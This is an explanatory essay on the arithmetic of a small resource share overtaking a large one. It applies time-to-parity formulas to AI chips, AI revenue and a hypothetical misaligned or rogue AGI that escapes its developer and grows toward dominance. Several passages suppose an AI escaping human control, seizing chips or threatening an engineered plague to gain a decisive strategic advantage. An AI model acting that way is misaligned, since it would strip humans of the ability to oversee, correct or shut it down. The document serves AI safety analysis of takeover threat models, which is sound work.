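# How fast a small share of resources can overtake a large one

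## What it means for a small share to overtake a large one

When two parties own unequal amounts of something that grows by reinvestment, such as money or factories, the one that starts with less can end up with more if it grows faster for long enough. The same arithmetic applies to a young company gaining on an old one and to a poor country gaining on a rich one. One worry in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, is that an AI system that escapes human control might start with very little and grow by reinvestment until it is dominant.

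In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano started with a simple case in which AI systems that do not share human goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He asked whether humans could then expect to shape at least 99% of the long-run future. He thought this was a plausible default, assuming humans can match whatever methods the AI uses to gain influence, and then listed eleven ways that assumption could fail.

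The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI system as aligned if it tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misaligned if it tends to use them in ways that conflict with those. Whose intentions count depends on the context; in Christiano's set-up, the aligned side is humanity and the AI systems that work for it. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems, which in the glossary includes the chips, software and data centres.

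An AI that starts with only 1% can leave humans with almost nothing only if its share grows. Mark Xu's essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two things that would both have to go wrong. First, humanity would have to hand some of its power (roughly, flexible influence over the future) to an AI system that does not give it back, much as an investor loses money to a Ponzi scheme. Second, the AI would have to use that power to get more, and do this faster than humans do. The first mistake alone leads to a limited loss. Giving away half of their power would be a great loss for humans but, in Xu's accounting, not an existential catastrophe, because they would still have the other half. Likewise, if an AI received a tenth of the power and used all of it to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, humanity would lose only that tenth.

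### Growth by multiplication

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number in every equal stretch of time. Someone who starts with one server and doubles the stock every year has 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. Someone who instead buys one new server a year has 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5, which is linear growth. Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

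The growth factor is the number by which a holding multiplies in a year, which is 2 for the doubling servers and 1.03 for the economy. The doubling time is how long the holding takes to become twice as large. It is one year for a growth factor of 2, six months for a factor of 4 (two doublings a year), and about 23 years for a factor of 1.03.

Suppose one holder has 1 server and everyone else together has 4. The first is the smaller holder, and everyone else, counted as a single holder, is the majority. The smaller holder's share is its holding divided by the total, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. The size ratio is the majority's holding divided by the smaller holder's, here 4. If the smaller holder's servers double every year while the majority's stay at 4, the size ratio falls to 2 after one year and to 1 after two. At a size ratio of 1, called parity, each has half of the total.

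A 1% share means a size ratio of 99, since the majority has 99 units for every one that the smaller holder has. A 0.1% share means a ratio of 999. Writing r for the size ratio, the conversion is

share = 1 / (1 + r).

The ratio is easier to work with than the share. When both sides grow at steady rates, the ratio is multiplied by the same number every year, while the share changes unevenly. Halving a ratio of 99 raises the smaller holder's share from 1% to about 2%, while halving a ratio of 2 raises it from 33% to 50%. The relative growth is the same in both cases, but the share barely changes for a long time and then rises quickly.

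### Why equal growth freezes shares

Suppose the smaller holder starts with 1 unit, the majority starts with 99, and both double every year. After one year they have 2 and 198, and after ten years they have 1,024 and 101,376. The smaller holder's share stays at 1% throughout.

The reason is a cancellation. Let the holders start with a and b, and let both have the growth factor f. After t years the smaller holder's share is

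a × fᵗ / (a × fᵗ + b × fᵗ) = a / (a + b).

When both holders' resources grow by the same factor, the factor cancels out and their shares stay the same, whether both grow by 3% a year or a thousandfold. The factor can change from year to year, as long as it is the same for both holders.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the point with national economies. If the United States has eight times the output of the United Kingdom and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always have eight times the output. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. At that pace, economies of sizes 8 and 1 would grow to 64 and 8 over 90 years. The ratio would still be 8 if both doubled every year instead.

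The absolute gap does widen. In the example with 1 and 99 units, it grows from 98 units to more than 100,000 in ten years. But if influence depends on how much one has compared with others, as Xu assumes, the wider gap does not affect influence.

This calculation assumes that a holder's growth factor does not depend on its size. If larger economies grow faster because of their size, the larger of two otherwise identical economies will keep growing relative to the smaller, and the calculation needs a different model.

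### Two investors with unequal growth

In Xu's example of unequal growth, an investor has $100 and mistakenly gives $50 of it to a competing firm. Each year, the investor doubles the remaining money and the competitor triples its money. Xu observes that the competitor's share rises every year and approaches 100%. We calculated the yearly figures below from those two growth factors.

| Year | Investor who doubles | Competitor who triples | Competitor's share |
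|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 50.0% |
| 1 | $100 | $150 | 60.0% |
| 2 | $200 | $450 | 69.2% |
| 3 | $400 | $1,350 | 77.1% |
| 4 | $800 | $4,050 | 83.5% |
| 5 | $1,600 | $12,150 | 88.4% |
| 6 | $3,200 | $36,450 | 91.9% |
| 7 | $6,400 | $109,350 | 94.5% |
| 8 | $12,800 | $328,050 | 96.2% |
| 9 | $25,600 | $984,150 | 97.5% |
| 10 | $51,200 | $2,952,450 | 98.3% |

After ten years the slower investor has 1,024 times the original stake, which is an excellent return by any ordinary standard, but that investor's share of the combined wealth has fallen from half to less than 2%.

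The last column depends on the competitor's growth factor divided by the investor's, which is 3 / 2 = 1.5. Relative to the investor, the competitor becomes 1.5 times larger each year and about 58 times larger over ten years. Growth factors of 20 and 30 would give the same shares, because 30 / 20 is also 1.5. With growth factors of 1.03 and 1.04, the quotient is only about 1.01, and the faster party would have 52.4% after ten years.

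If the competitor instead starts with $1 against the investor's $57.67, a share of 1.7%, and the growth factors stay the same, its share reaches 50% after ten years. The climb from 50% to 98.3% also took ten years.

A misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources is in the position of that one-dollar competitor, though it has somewhat further to grow. Whether it catches up with the majority depends on both how much faster its resources grow and how many years that advantage lasts. A small advantage is enough if it lasts for centuries, and a large one may let the AI catch up before anybody responds. The time-to-parity formula gives the number of years needed for a given advantage.

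A majority with plenty of aligned AI might expand far faster than any economy has so far, and a growth rate that easily beats a slow majority can lose to a fast one. If the majority grew tenfold a year, Xu's competitor would fall behind by tripling. Starting from equal shares, it would hold only 23% of the total after one year. To regain its old advantage of 1.5, it would have to grow fifteenfold. Whether that is harder than tripling against a rival who doubles depends on where the advantage comes from. A technique that makes every unit of investment yield 50% more might work at any growth rate, but a lead of a few percentage points a year would make little difference in an economy that grows tenfold. So the second thing to find out is how a majority's fast growth affects the advantage that the smaller holder needs.

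### Parity as a finishing line

Parity is a convenient endpoint for measuring how long overtaking takes. A size ratio of 1 means the same thing for money, chips or electricity, and we can calculate when it will be reached without guessing how a fight would go. Because the calculation leaves that out, it is of little use for predicting who would win.

A party could prevail with much less than half of all resources. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom's term for the relevant condition, a "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough of an advantage, technological or otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. The definition doesn't mention a share of resources. Christiano gives the example of an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague, which would hurt humans far more than machines. He also imagines a faction with 1% that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even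 split, in a case where the other 99% can't copy the tactic. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

Counting everyone else as a single holder also overstates the majority's strength, because the majority consists of states, companies and individuals who may not act together. Forethought puts the United States, the largest economy, at about 25% of world output. An AI with a quarter of world output would therefore already match the United States, at a size ratio of 3.

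A holder can also become capable of more harm while its share stays the same. In the example where both sides double every year, the smaller holder stays at 1%, but after ten years it has about ten times as much as the whole world had at the start. If a weapon has a fixed price, the smaller holder can eventually afford it without increasing its share.

Parity in compute can also overstate a misaligned AI's position. The AI might own half of the world's chips, but in data centres that the majority can still disconnect.

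Other modellers have used different thresholds. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, which models competing pools of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, sets its high-risk threshold at a 10% uncooperative share and describes that choice as somewhat arbitrary. The growth needed is easy to recalculate for other thresholds. A holder that starts with 1% must grow 11-fold relative to the majority to reach a 10% share, 99-fold to reach parity and 891-fold to reach 90%. If its growth advantage is constant, it reaches 10% a little more than halfway through the time it takes to reach parity.

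## Calculating the time to parity

If both holders grow at steady rates, the time the smaller one needs to reach parity depends on how far behind it starts and how much faster it grows than the larger one. The formula is simple to derive and can be calculated by hand with a pocket calculator.

### Deriving the formula

Let r be the size ratio at the start, S the smaller holder's growth factor and M the majority's. In one year the majority's holding grows M-fold and the smaller holder's grows S-fold, so the ratio goes from r to r × M / S. After T years it is

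r × (M / S)ᵀ.

Parity comes when this equals 1, which happens when

(S / M)ᵀ = r.

In other words, the smaller holder has to grow r-fold relative to the majority, and each year multiplies its relative size by S / M. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides brings T down from the exponent. Natural logarithms, written ln, turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of a number raised to the power T is T times the logarithm of the number. This gives

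T × ln(S / M) = ln(r), or T = ln(r) / ln(S / M).

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference: ln(S / M) = ln(S) − ln(M). The logarithm of a holder's yearly growth factor is its growth rate, and the smaller holder's growth rate minus the majority's is the growth edge. So

time to parity = ln(r) / growth edge.

A growth rate in this sense is close to the familiar percentage when growth is slow. Growth of 3% a year is a rate of 0.0296. The two differ more when growth is fast. Doubling in a year is 100% growth but a rate of 0.693, and tripling in a year is 200% growth but a rate of 1.099.

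For a 1% share, r is 99 and its natural logarithm is 4.595. If the smaller holder triples every year while the majority doubles, their growth rates differ by 1.0986 − 0.6931 = 0.4055, and they reach parity after 4.595 / 0.4055 = 11.3 years.

Economists use the same equation for poor countries catching up with rich ones. Kant (2018), in *Income Convergence and the Catch-up Index*, derived it to find how many years it takes for a country's income per person to equal that of a richer benchmark, usually the United States. Kant notes that the answer depends on both the initial ratio and the relative growth rate, and considers the growth rate more important because its effect accumulates. In the formula, halving the growth edge doubles the time to parity, while the size ratio would have to be squared, from 99 to 9,801, to have the same effect.

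The formula needs a positive edge, but not a constant one. Parity comes when the yearly edges add up to ln(r), so a temporary advantage can end before parity is reached. Suppose a 1% holder doubles relative to the majority every year for five years and then loses its advantage. Its 32-fold relative growth raises its share to 24%, and the share stays at that level.

### Counting in doublings

It is often easier to count how many times the smaller holder must double relative to the majority. Each such doubling halves the size ratio. Starting from 1%, successive doublings bring the share to about 2%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and 39.3%, and a seventh would take it past half. The exact number needed is ln(r) / ln(2):

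- from a 1% share, ln(99) / ln(2) = 6.6 doublings
- from a 0.1% share, ln(999) / ln(2) = 10.0 doublings.

To reach parity, a holder that starts with 0.1% of all resources must double its resources about ten more times than the majority does. If the majority doubles ten times in ten years, the smaller holder must double about twenty times in that period, or once every six months.

Starting with a share ten times smaller adds only 3.3 doublings, which helps when the starting share is poorly known. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) that escapes from the company that built it. They suppose that the company starts with between 100 and 1,000,000 times the AGI's resources. That range spans a factor of 10,000, but the number of doublings needed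 to catch up ranges only from 6.6 to 19.9, so the time to parity varies by a factor of three.

People also handle doubling times better than percentage growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary epidemic that grows from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, the same amount that a 0.1% holder must gain on the majority. Working without calculators, students who were told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000 cases after 30 days, and 90% of them guessed too low. Those who were told that cases doubled every three days gave a median of 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. When students were instead asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct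 30 days, whichever way the growth was described. The time-to-parity formula also gives the time to reach a threshold, so it at least puts the problem in the form that people find easier.

### The log-odds line

The share rises unevenly, but a change of scale turns its path into a straight line. The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder. A 1% share has odds of 1 to 99 and a 50% share has odds of 1 to 1, so the odds are simply 1 / r. With steady growth they multiply by S / M every year, and their logarithm, the log-odds, therefore rises by the same amount every year:

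log-odds after t years = log-odds at the start + growth edge × t.

The smaller holder reaches parity when the log-odds of its share reach zero. We calculated how much of the increase in log-odds occurs in each stage, and how long each stage takes if the smaller holder's resources triple in the time the majority's double.

| Change in share | Growth relative to the majority | Doublings gained | Years |
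|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 10.1-fold | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 1% to 10% | 11-fold | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 10% to 50% | 9-fold | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 50% to 90% | 9-fold | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Growing from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point to the share but takes about as long as growing from 10% to 50%. A holder that starts at 0.1% reaches 1% a third of the way through its time to parity, and 10% two thirds of the way through. A different edge changes the years in the last column but not these fractions.

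Epidemiologists use this line to track new variants of a virus. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé et al., 2022) states that if the older strains of SARS-CoV-2 and an emerging variant each grow exponentially, the log-odds of the variant's share rise in a straight line, with a slope equal to the difference between the two growth rates. Researchers can therefore estimate a variant's advantage by fitting a line to the log-odds of its share, even while the variant is still rare. The same method would work for a company's share of a market or an AI's share of the world's chips, given a series of measurements.

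The fitted line is reliable only if the edge stays constant. *A data‐driven sliding‐window pairwise comparative approach for the estimation of transmission fitness* handles this by fitting the logarithm of the ratio between two variants over short periods, and selecting periods in which a straight line fits well. Blanquart and colleagues simulated a case where the edge changes sign. If a variant takes less time to pass from one person to the next than older strains do, it gains share while the epidemic is growing because it goes through more rounds of infection. When transmission declines, the same variant can lose share without having changed, so an edge measured in one period can depend on how fast everything else was growing at the time.

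### Times for a given edge, and edges for a given deadline

The table below gives our calculated times to parity for a range of edges. The first column is S / M, the factor by which the smaller holder grows relative to the majority each year.

| Relative growth per year (S / M) | Growth edge | Years from 1% | Years from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.010 | 462 | 694 |
| 1.02 | 0.020 | 232 | 349 |
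| 1.05 | 0.049 | 94 | 142 |
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 48 | 72 |
| 1.25 | 0.223 | 21 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 11.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

When the yearly relative gain is small, a shortcut similar to the investor's rule of 70 for doubling times gives the approximate time to parity. The number of years is about 460 divided by the gain in percent for a starting share of 1%, and about 690 divided by the gain for a starting share of 0.1%.

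A small holder with an ordinary commercial advantage takes a very long time to reach parity. If it starts with a 1% share and grows by 5% a year while the majority grows by 3%, it gains about 1.9% a year relative to the majority and needs 239 years. To reach parity within a decade from the same start, it would have to gain more than 50% a year relative to the majority.

Often the deadline is the known quantity, or at least the one that people have a guess about. The majority might expect to detect and shut down a misaligned AI within five years, for example, and want to know how fast the AI would have to grow to reach parity first. Rearranging the formula answers this. Since (S / M)ᵀ = r, the relative growth needed each year is the T-th root of r, and so

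required growth factor = M × r^(1/T).

We calculated the multiplier r^(1/T) for several deadlines.

| Deadline | Multiplier from 1% | Multiplier from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99 | 999 |
| 2 years | 9.9 | 31.6 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 20 years | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 50 years | 1.10 | 1.15 |

To reach parity in ten years, a 1% holder needs an annual growth factor 1.58 times the majority's. Halving the deadline squares this multiplier, so it rises steeply as the deadline shortens, to 2.5 for five years and 99 for one year.

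A holder that starts with 1% of resources must grow by 63% a year to reach parity in ten years if the majority grows by 3% a year. If the majority doubles every year, the smaller holder must grow 3.2-fold every year. If the majority grows tenfold every year, the smaller holder must grow 15.8-fold.

### Tripling against doubling, year by year

In the case that takes 11.3 years to reach parity, the smaller holder starts with 1 unit and the majority holder starts with 99. Each year, the smaller holding triples while the larger one doubles.

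| Year | Smaller holder | Majority | Absolute gap | Size ratio | Smaller holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 198 | 195 | 66 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 396 | 387 | 44 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 27 | 792 | 765 | 29.3 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 81 | 1,584 | 1,503 | 19.6 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 243 | 3,168 | 2,925 | 13.0 | 7.1% |
| 6 | 729 | 6,336 | 5,607 | 8.7 | 10.3% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 12,672 | 10,485 | 5.8 | 14.7% |
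| 8 | 6,561 | 25,344 | 18,783 | 3.9 | 20.6% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 50,688 | 31,005 | 2.6 | 28.0% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 101,376 | 42,327 | 1.7 | 36.8% |
| 11 | 177,147 | 202,752 | 25,605 | 1.1 | 46.6% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 405,504 | −125,937 | 0.76 | 56.7% |

The absolute gap widens every year for ten years, from 98 units to more than 42,000, then closes in sixteen months as the two sides reach parity. Anyone tracking only the gap would see the majority pulling away until year ten.

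The gap starts to close only when the smaller holder adds more in a year than the majority does. Here the smaller holder grows by 200% a year and the majority by 100%, so the gap starts to close once the majority is less than twice as large. This happens between years nine and ten.

Kant proves the general rule for national incomes, that faster growth by the poorer country is necessary but not sufficient for the gap to narrow. In one of Kant's examples, the United States has an income of $24,000 per person, and a poor country starts at $300 and gains 1% a year on the United States. The gap widens for 409 years, and by the formula it then takes only about thirty more for incomes to become equal, or about 440 in total. If the poor country instead starts at $4,800 and gains 5% a year, the gap widens for only nine years, and incomes become equal after about 33.

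Ulearngo's online textbook chapter *The Slowness of Convergence* has a milder example. A country with $4,000 per person grows by 7% a year and one with $40,000 grows by 2%. After 30 years they have $30,450 and $72,450. The ratio has fallen from 10 to 2.4, but the gap has grown from $36,000 to $42,000. By the formula, the two reach parity after 48 years if the poorer country can keep up its pace. According to the chapter, the poorer country's growth may slow as it runs out of opportunities to catch up.

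Extending the share in a straight line is also misleading. In the tripling case, the share rises from 1% to 7.1% over the first five years, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that pace it would need another 35 years to reach 50%, but it actually needs only 6.3. Extending the log-odds in a straight line from the same two measurements gives the right answer.

### Generative AI and the world economy

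Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is an example with real figures and a starting share near 0.1%. The arithmetic is the same, although the industry as a whole isn't a misaligned AI and its revenue isn't a stock of resources that it owns.

In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) cite an estimate that the AI industry's revenue is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. They calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would take about six years to match the current world economy. The formula gives a similar result, ln(1,000) / ln(3) = 6.3 years.

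You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They use it to present two possibilities, that growth slows within six years or that AI dramatically reshapes the whole economy. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue, and their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so the assumption of tripling is not arbitrary. Using the combined figure excludes the effect of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI.

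The six years refer to a fixed target, the world economy at its present size. In the meantime the rest of the economy will grow as well. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 as 3.1%, after growth of 3.5% in 2025. If everything outside generative AI grows by 3% a year, the edge is ln(3 / 1.03) = 1.069, and parity comes after

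ln(999) / 1.069 = 6.5 years.

If the rest grows by 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, the small share's growth advantage falls to ln(3 / 1.3) = 0.836, and parity comes after 8.3 years. Ignoring the growth of the rest hardly matters at 3%, because tripling is so much faster, but at 30% it makes the estimate two years too short.

AI revenue is part of the world economy, so the 3% and 30% growth rates have to apply only to the rest of the economy. If the total grew by 3% a year while AI revenue tripled each year, AI would be the entire economy after 6.5 years, and every other industry would have shrunk to nothing. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year instead, AI is half of the total after 6.5 years.

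An industry that triples every year would therefore soon push total growth well above 3%. If the rest of the economy kept growing at 3%, we calculate that the total would grow by 3.2% in the first year, 16% in the fifth and 37% in the sixth. By then, that industry alone would be producing explosive growth in the economy as a whole.

The starting figure is rough. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion, which makes $200 billion about one part in 590. With this starting share, which is about 70% larger, tripling every year reaches the present size of the economy in 5.8 years instead of 6.3.

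A more basic mismatch is that revenue and gross domestic product measure different things. A company's revenue includes the money it pays its suppliers, but the World Bank counts only value added, which excludes those payments. You and Bye set aside the exact relation between AI revenue and output. Revenue growth also includes inflation, while the 3% growth figure does not. World output rose by 6% in current dollars in 2025, and using that rate would move parity from 6.5 years to 6.6.

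An error in the growth factor changes the result much more. If revenue doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows by 3%, parity takes 10.4 years. If the rest grows by 30%, it takes 16. The growth factor may well change over time, too. One possibility that You and Bye describe is that AI companies' growth slows as they mature, from tripling to doubling, then to 50% and finally to 20–30% a year. Suppose that revenue triples in the first year, doubles in the second, grows by 50% in the third and by 25% a year after that, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Adding up the yearly edges gives parity after about 28 years. The first three years supply nearly a third of the total edge needed, and the remainder takes about 25 more years.

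The same method works for thresholds below parity. You and Bye note that on the current trend, the leading AI companies are less than four years from earning as much as the world economy now adds in a year. World output rose by about $6.7 trillion in 2025, which is 64 times the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Closing that gap would take ln(64) / ln(3) = 3.8 years.

### A hedge fund and its former employee

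Most mistakes in these calculations come from the growth figures. Xu and Shulman give an example that shows how much the result can depend on a single phrase. To illustrate how far behind an escaped AGI would be, they imagine an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who goes rogue with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They write that even with a "2x higher yearly growth rate" than the fund, the employee would need 13 years to have a similar amount.

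A commenter called Hoagy got a very different result, calculating that equality takes 189 years if the fund earns 5% a year and the employee earns 10%.

The two answers use different meanings of "2x". The 13-year answer assumes the employee's resources double relative to the fund's every year, which produces a 10,000-fold relative gain in ln(10,000) / ln(2) = 13.3 years. If the fund grows by 5% a year, its growth factor is 1.05, so the employee's must be twice that, or 2.10. That is a return of 110% a year, which few readers would describe as twice 5%.

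Hoagy's reading is more natural, but the calculation is slightly off because it treats the difference between 10% and 5% as the yearly gain, which gives ln(10,000) / ln(1.05) = 189 years. The employee's wealth relative to the fund actually grows by a factor of 1.10 / 1.05 = 1.0476, or 4.76%, each year, so the exact time is ln(10,000) / ln(1.10 / 1.05) = 198 years.

189 years is correct under another reading, in which the employee's logarithmic growth rate is twice the fund's. The employee's annual growth factor is then 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, so the employee gains exactly 5% a year on the fund.

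| Meaning of "2x", for a fund that earns 5% | Employee's yearly return | Time to equality |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the growth factor | 110% | 13.3 years |
| Twice the logarithmic growth rate | 10.25% | 189 years |
| Twice the percentage return | 10% | 198 years |

The readings come close together only for a fund that doubles every year. Twice the growth factor and twice the logarithmic rate then both mean quadrupling, which gives equality after 13.3 years. Twice the percentage return means 200% instead of 100%, so one fund triples each year while the other doubles, and equality takes 22.7 years.

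Subtracting percentages is a common shortcut, which Kant also uses. It is fairly accurate for ordinary economic growth. For the country that grows by 7% against 2%, it gives 47 years instead of the exact 48. The error is much larger when growth is fast. If the smaller holder's resources triple each year while the larger's double, subtracting 100% growth from 200% gives a relative gain of 100% a year, and a 1% holder would reach parity in 6.6 years. The true relative gain is 50% a year, so parity takes 11.3 years. Dividing the growth factors, or subtracting their logarithms, is accurate at any growth rate.

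People seem to have particular trouble with problems that involve two growth rates. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) returns to the students' answers about the epidemic, this time on a question about slowing the growth from 26% a day to 9%. The slowdown prevents about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median answer among students who saw percentages was 8,600. This underestimate was worse than their errors about each growth rate separately would suggest. Most of these students knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

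Hoagy also pointed out that the employee's capital can grow through returns or through new money from outside investors, as has happened at the asset manager BlackRock. Such inflows can easily outpace a yearly doubling. They belong in the growth factor if they arrive every year in proportion to the holder's existing capital, whereas a single large transfer changes the size ratio.

Xu and Shulman also argue that $100 million is the wrong starting figure for the employee. Someone who knows the fund's trading strategies may leave with closer to 10% of its value than 0.01%, because other funds would pay for that knowledge. This cuts the ratio from 10,000 to about 10. An employee who doubles relative to the fund every year then catches up in 3.3 years, and one who earns 10% a year while the fund earns 5% needs about 50 years instead of 198.

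## Choosing what to measure and finding the majority's growth rate

The yearly growth factor a smaller holder needs is a multiple of the majority's, which depends on the resource being measured. World output grows by about 3% a year, while the total computing power of the world's AI chips has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. Suppose a holder with a 1% share triples its resources every year. If the resource is income and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, the holder reaches parity with everyone else in 4.3 years. If the resource is AI computing power and everyone else's grows 2.6-fold a year, parity takes 32 years.

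### Five candidates

Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or shipped, based on company disclosures, financial reports and analysts' figures. Epoch counts computing power rather than chips, because a new chip is far more powerful than an old one. Its unit is the Nvidia H100, so a Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates have a margin of error of about 1.5-fold in either direction. The growth factor is more reliable than the total, because an error of the same percentage in every year doesn't affect it.

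The sum of these sales is the stock of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it grew about threefold in 2025, and Epoch AI earlier put average annual growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold, so growth seems to be slowing. The sum includes chips that have not yet been installed and ignores retirements, which matter little while most chips are recent.

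One can also count only the new chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

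Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to annual growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year.

How many AI agents a chip can run depends on its memory and its communication with other chips, as well as its operations per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes these factors in an index that compares chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

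Revenue has grown about as fast. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from an estimated $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, a pace of 7.5-fold a year (You and Bye). Growth may already be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The combined figure also slightly overstates growth, because Anthropic, which is growing faster, books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its cut. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the recent growth of leading developers as fivefold a year.

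| Resource | Latest yearly growth factor | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 1.03 | National accounts, after inflation |
| New AI chips per quarter | 2.5 | Quarterly sales since 2024, in H100-equivalents |
| Stock of AI chips | 2.6 | Cumulative sales, in H100-equivalents |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 | Chip sales and an index of inference performance |
| AI revenue | about 5 | Recent revenue of leading developers, extrapolated to a year |

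For an AI that has just escaped, the stock of chips is probably the most useful of these measures. The AI can't run without chips, and the number of copies it can run limits how much work it can do. Agent capacity is closer to what matters, but the index is new and the growth figure covers a single year. World output becomes the better measure once the AI needs things other than chips, such as factories and power stations.

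### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the chips in the world's data centres. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold in a quarter, a company's revenue or a country's output. If a flow grows at a steady rate, the stock it feeds eventually grows at the same rate, though this can take a few years.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the stock a year earlier. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13.3 million. We projected the stock by assuming that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

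| Year | New chips (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

The figures of 2.5 for new chips and 2.6 for the stock are consistent. The stock grew faster in 2025 because there were so few chips from earlier years compared with that year's sales, and its growth gradually slows to 2.5-fold as this effect fades.

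With growth this fast, old holdings soon make up only a small part of the total stock. Suppose an AI seizes 1% of the world's chips and then acquires no more, while everyone else's stock grows 2.6-fold a year. Its share falls to 0.39% after one year, 0.15% after two and 0.06% after three. If it instead starts with nothing but obtains 1% of all new chips each year, it has 0.62% of the stock after one year, which is already more than it would have kept from the seizure, 0.85% after two and 0.94% after three.

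### Shared and private efficiency gains

Better software lets the same chips do more work. If efficiency means the work done per unit of computing power, the size ratio in terms of work is

(majority's chips × majority's efficiency) / (smaller holder's chips × smaller holder's efficiency).

An improvement that both sides adopt doesn't change their shares, because it multiplies both sides' resources by the same number. If everyone gets a 900-fold gain, a 1% share is still 1%. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this is faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

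The same cancellation applies to the gap between 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power and 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents. The second figure is about 1.8 times the first because chips got better at running agents. A smaller holder that buys the same mix of chips as the majority gets the same 1.8-fold gain. Its required growth is therefore higher if one counts agents, but it doesn't need more chips.

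The number of agents also depends on which model they run. Li and Bye estimate how many agents the chips made between 2025 and 2027 could run, starting from projected shipments of the memory that limits chip production. Agents running the most capable models without a break would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion. A holder and its rivals can each multiply their agents' working hours at least 11-fold by changing models, without adding chips. Counts of agents are comparable between holders only if the agents are equally capable.

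A private efficiency gain does change the ratio. If only the smaller holder doubles what its chips can do, its effective share rises from 1% to about 2%, which is one of the 6.6 doublings it needs to reach parity. To get there through efficiency alone, it would have to be 99 times as efficient as everyone else.

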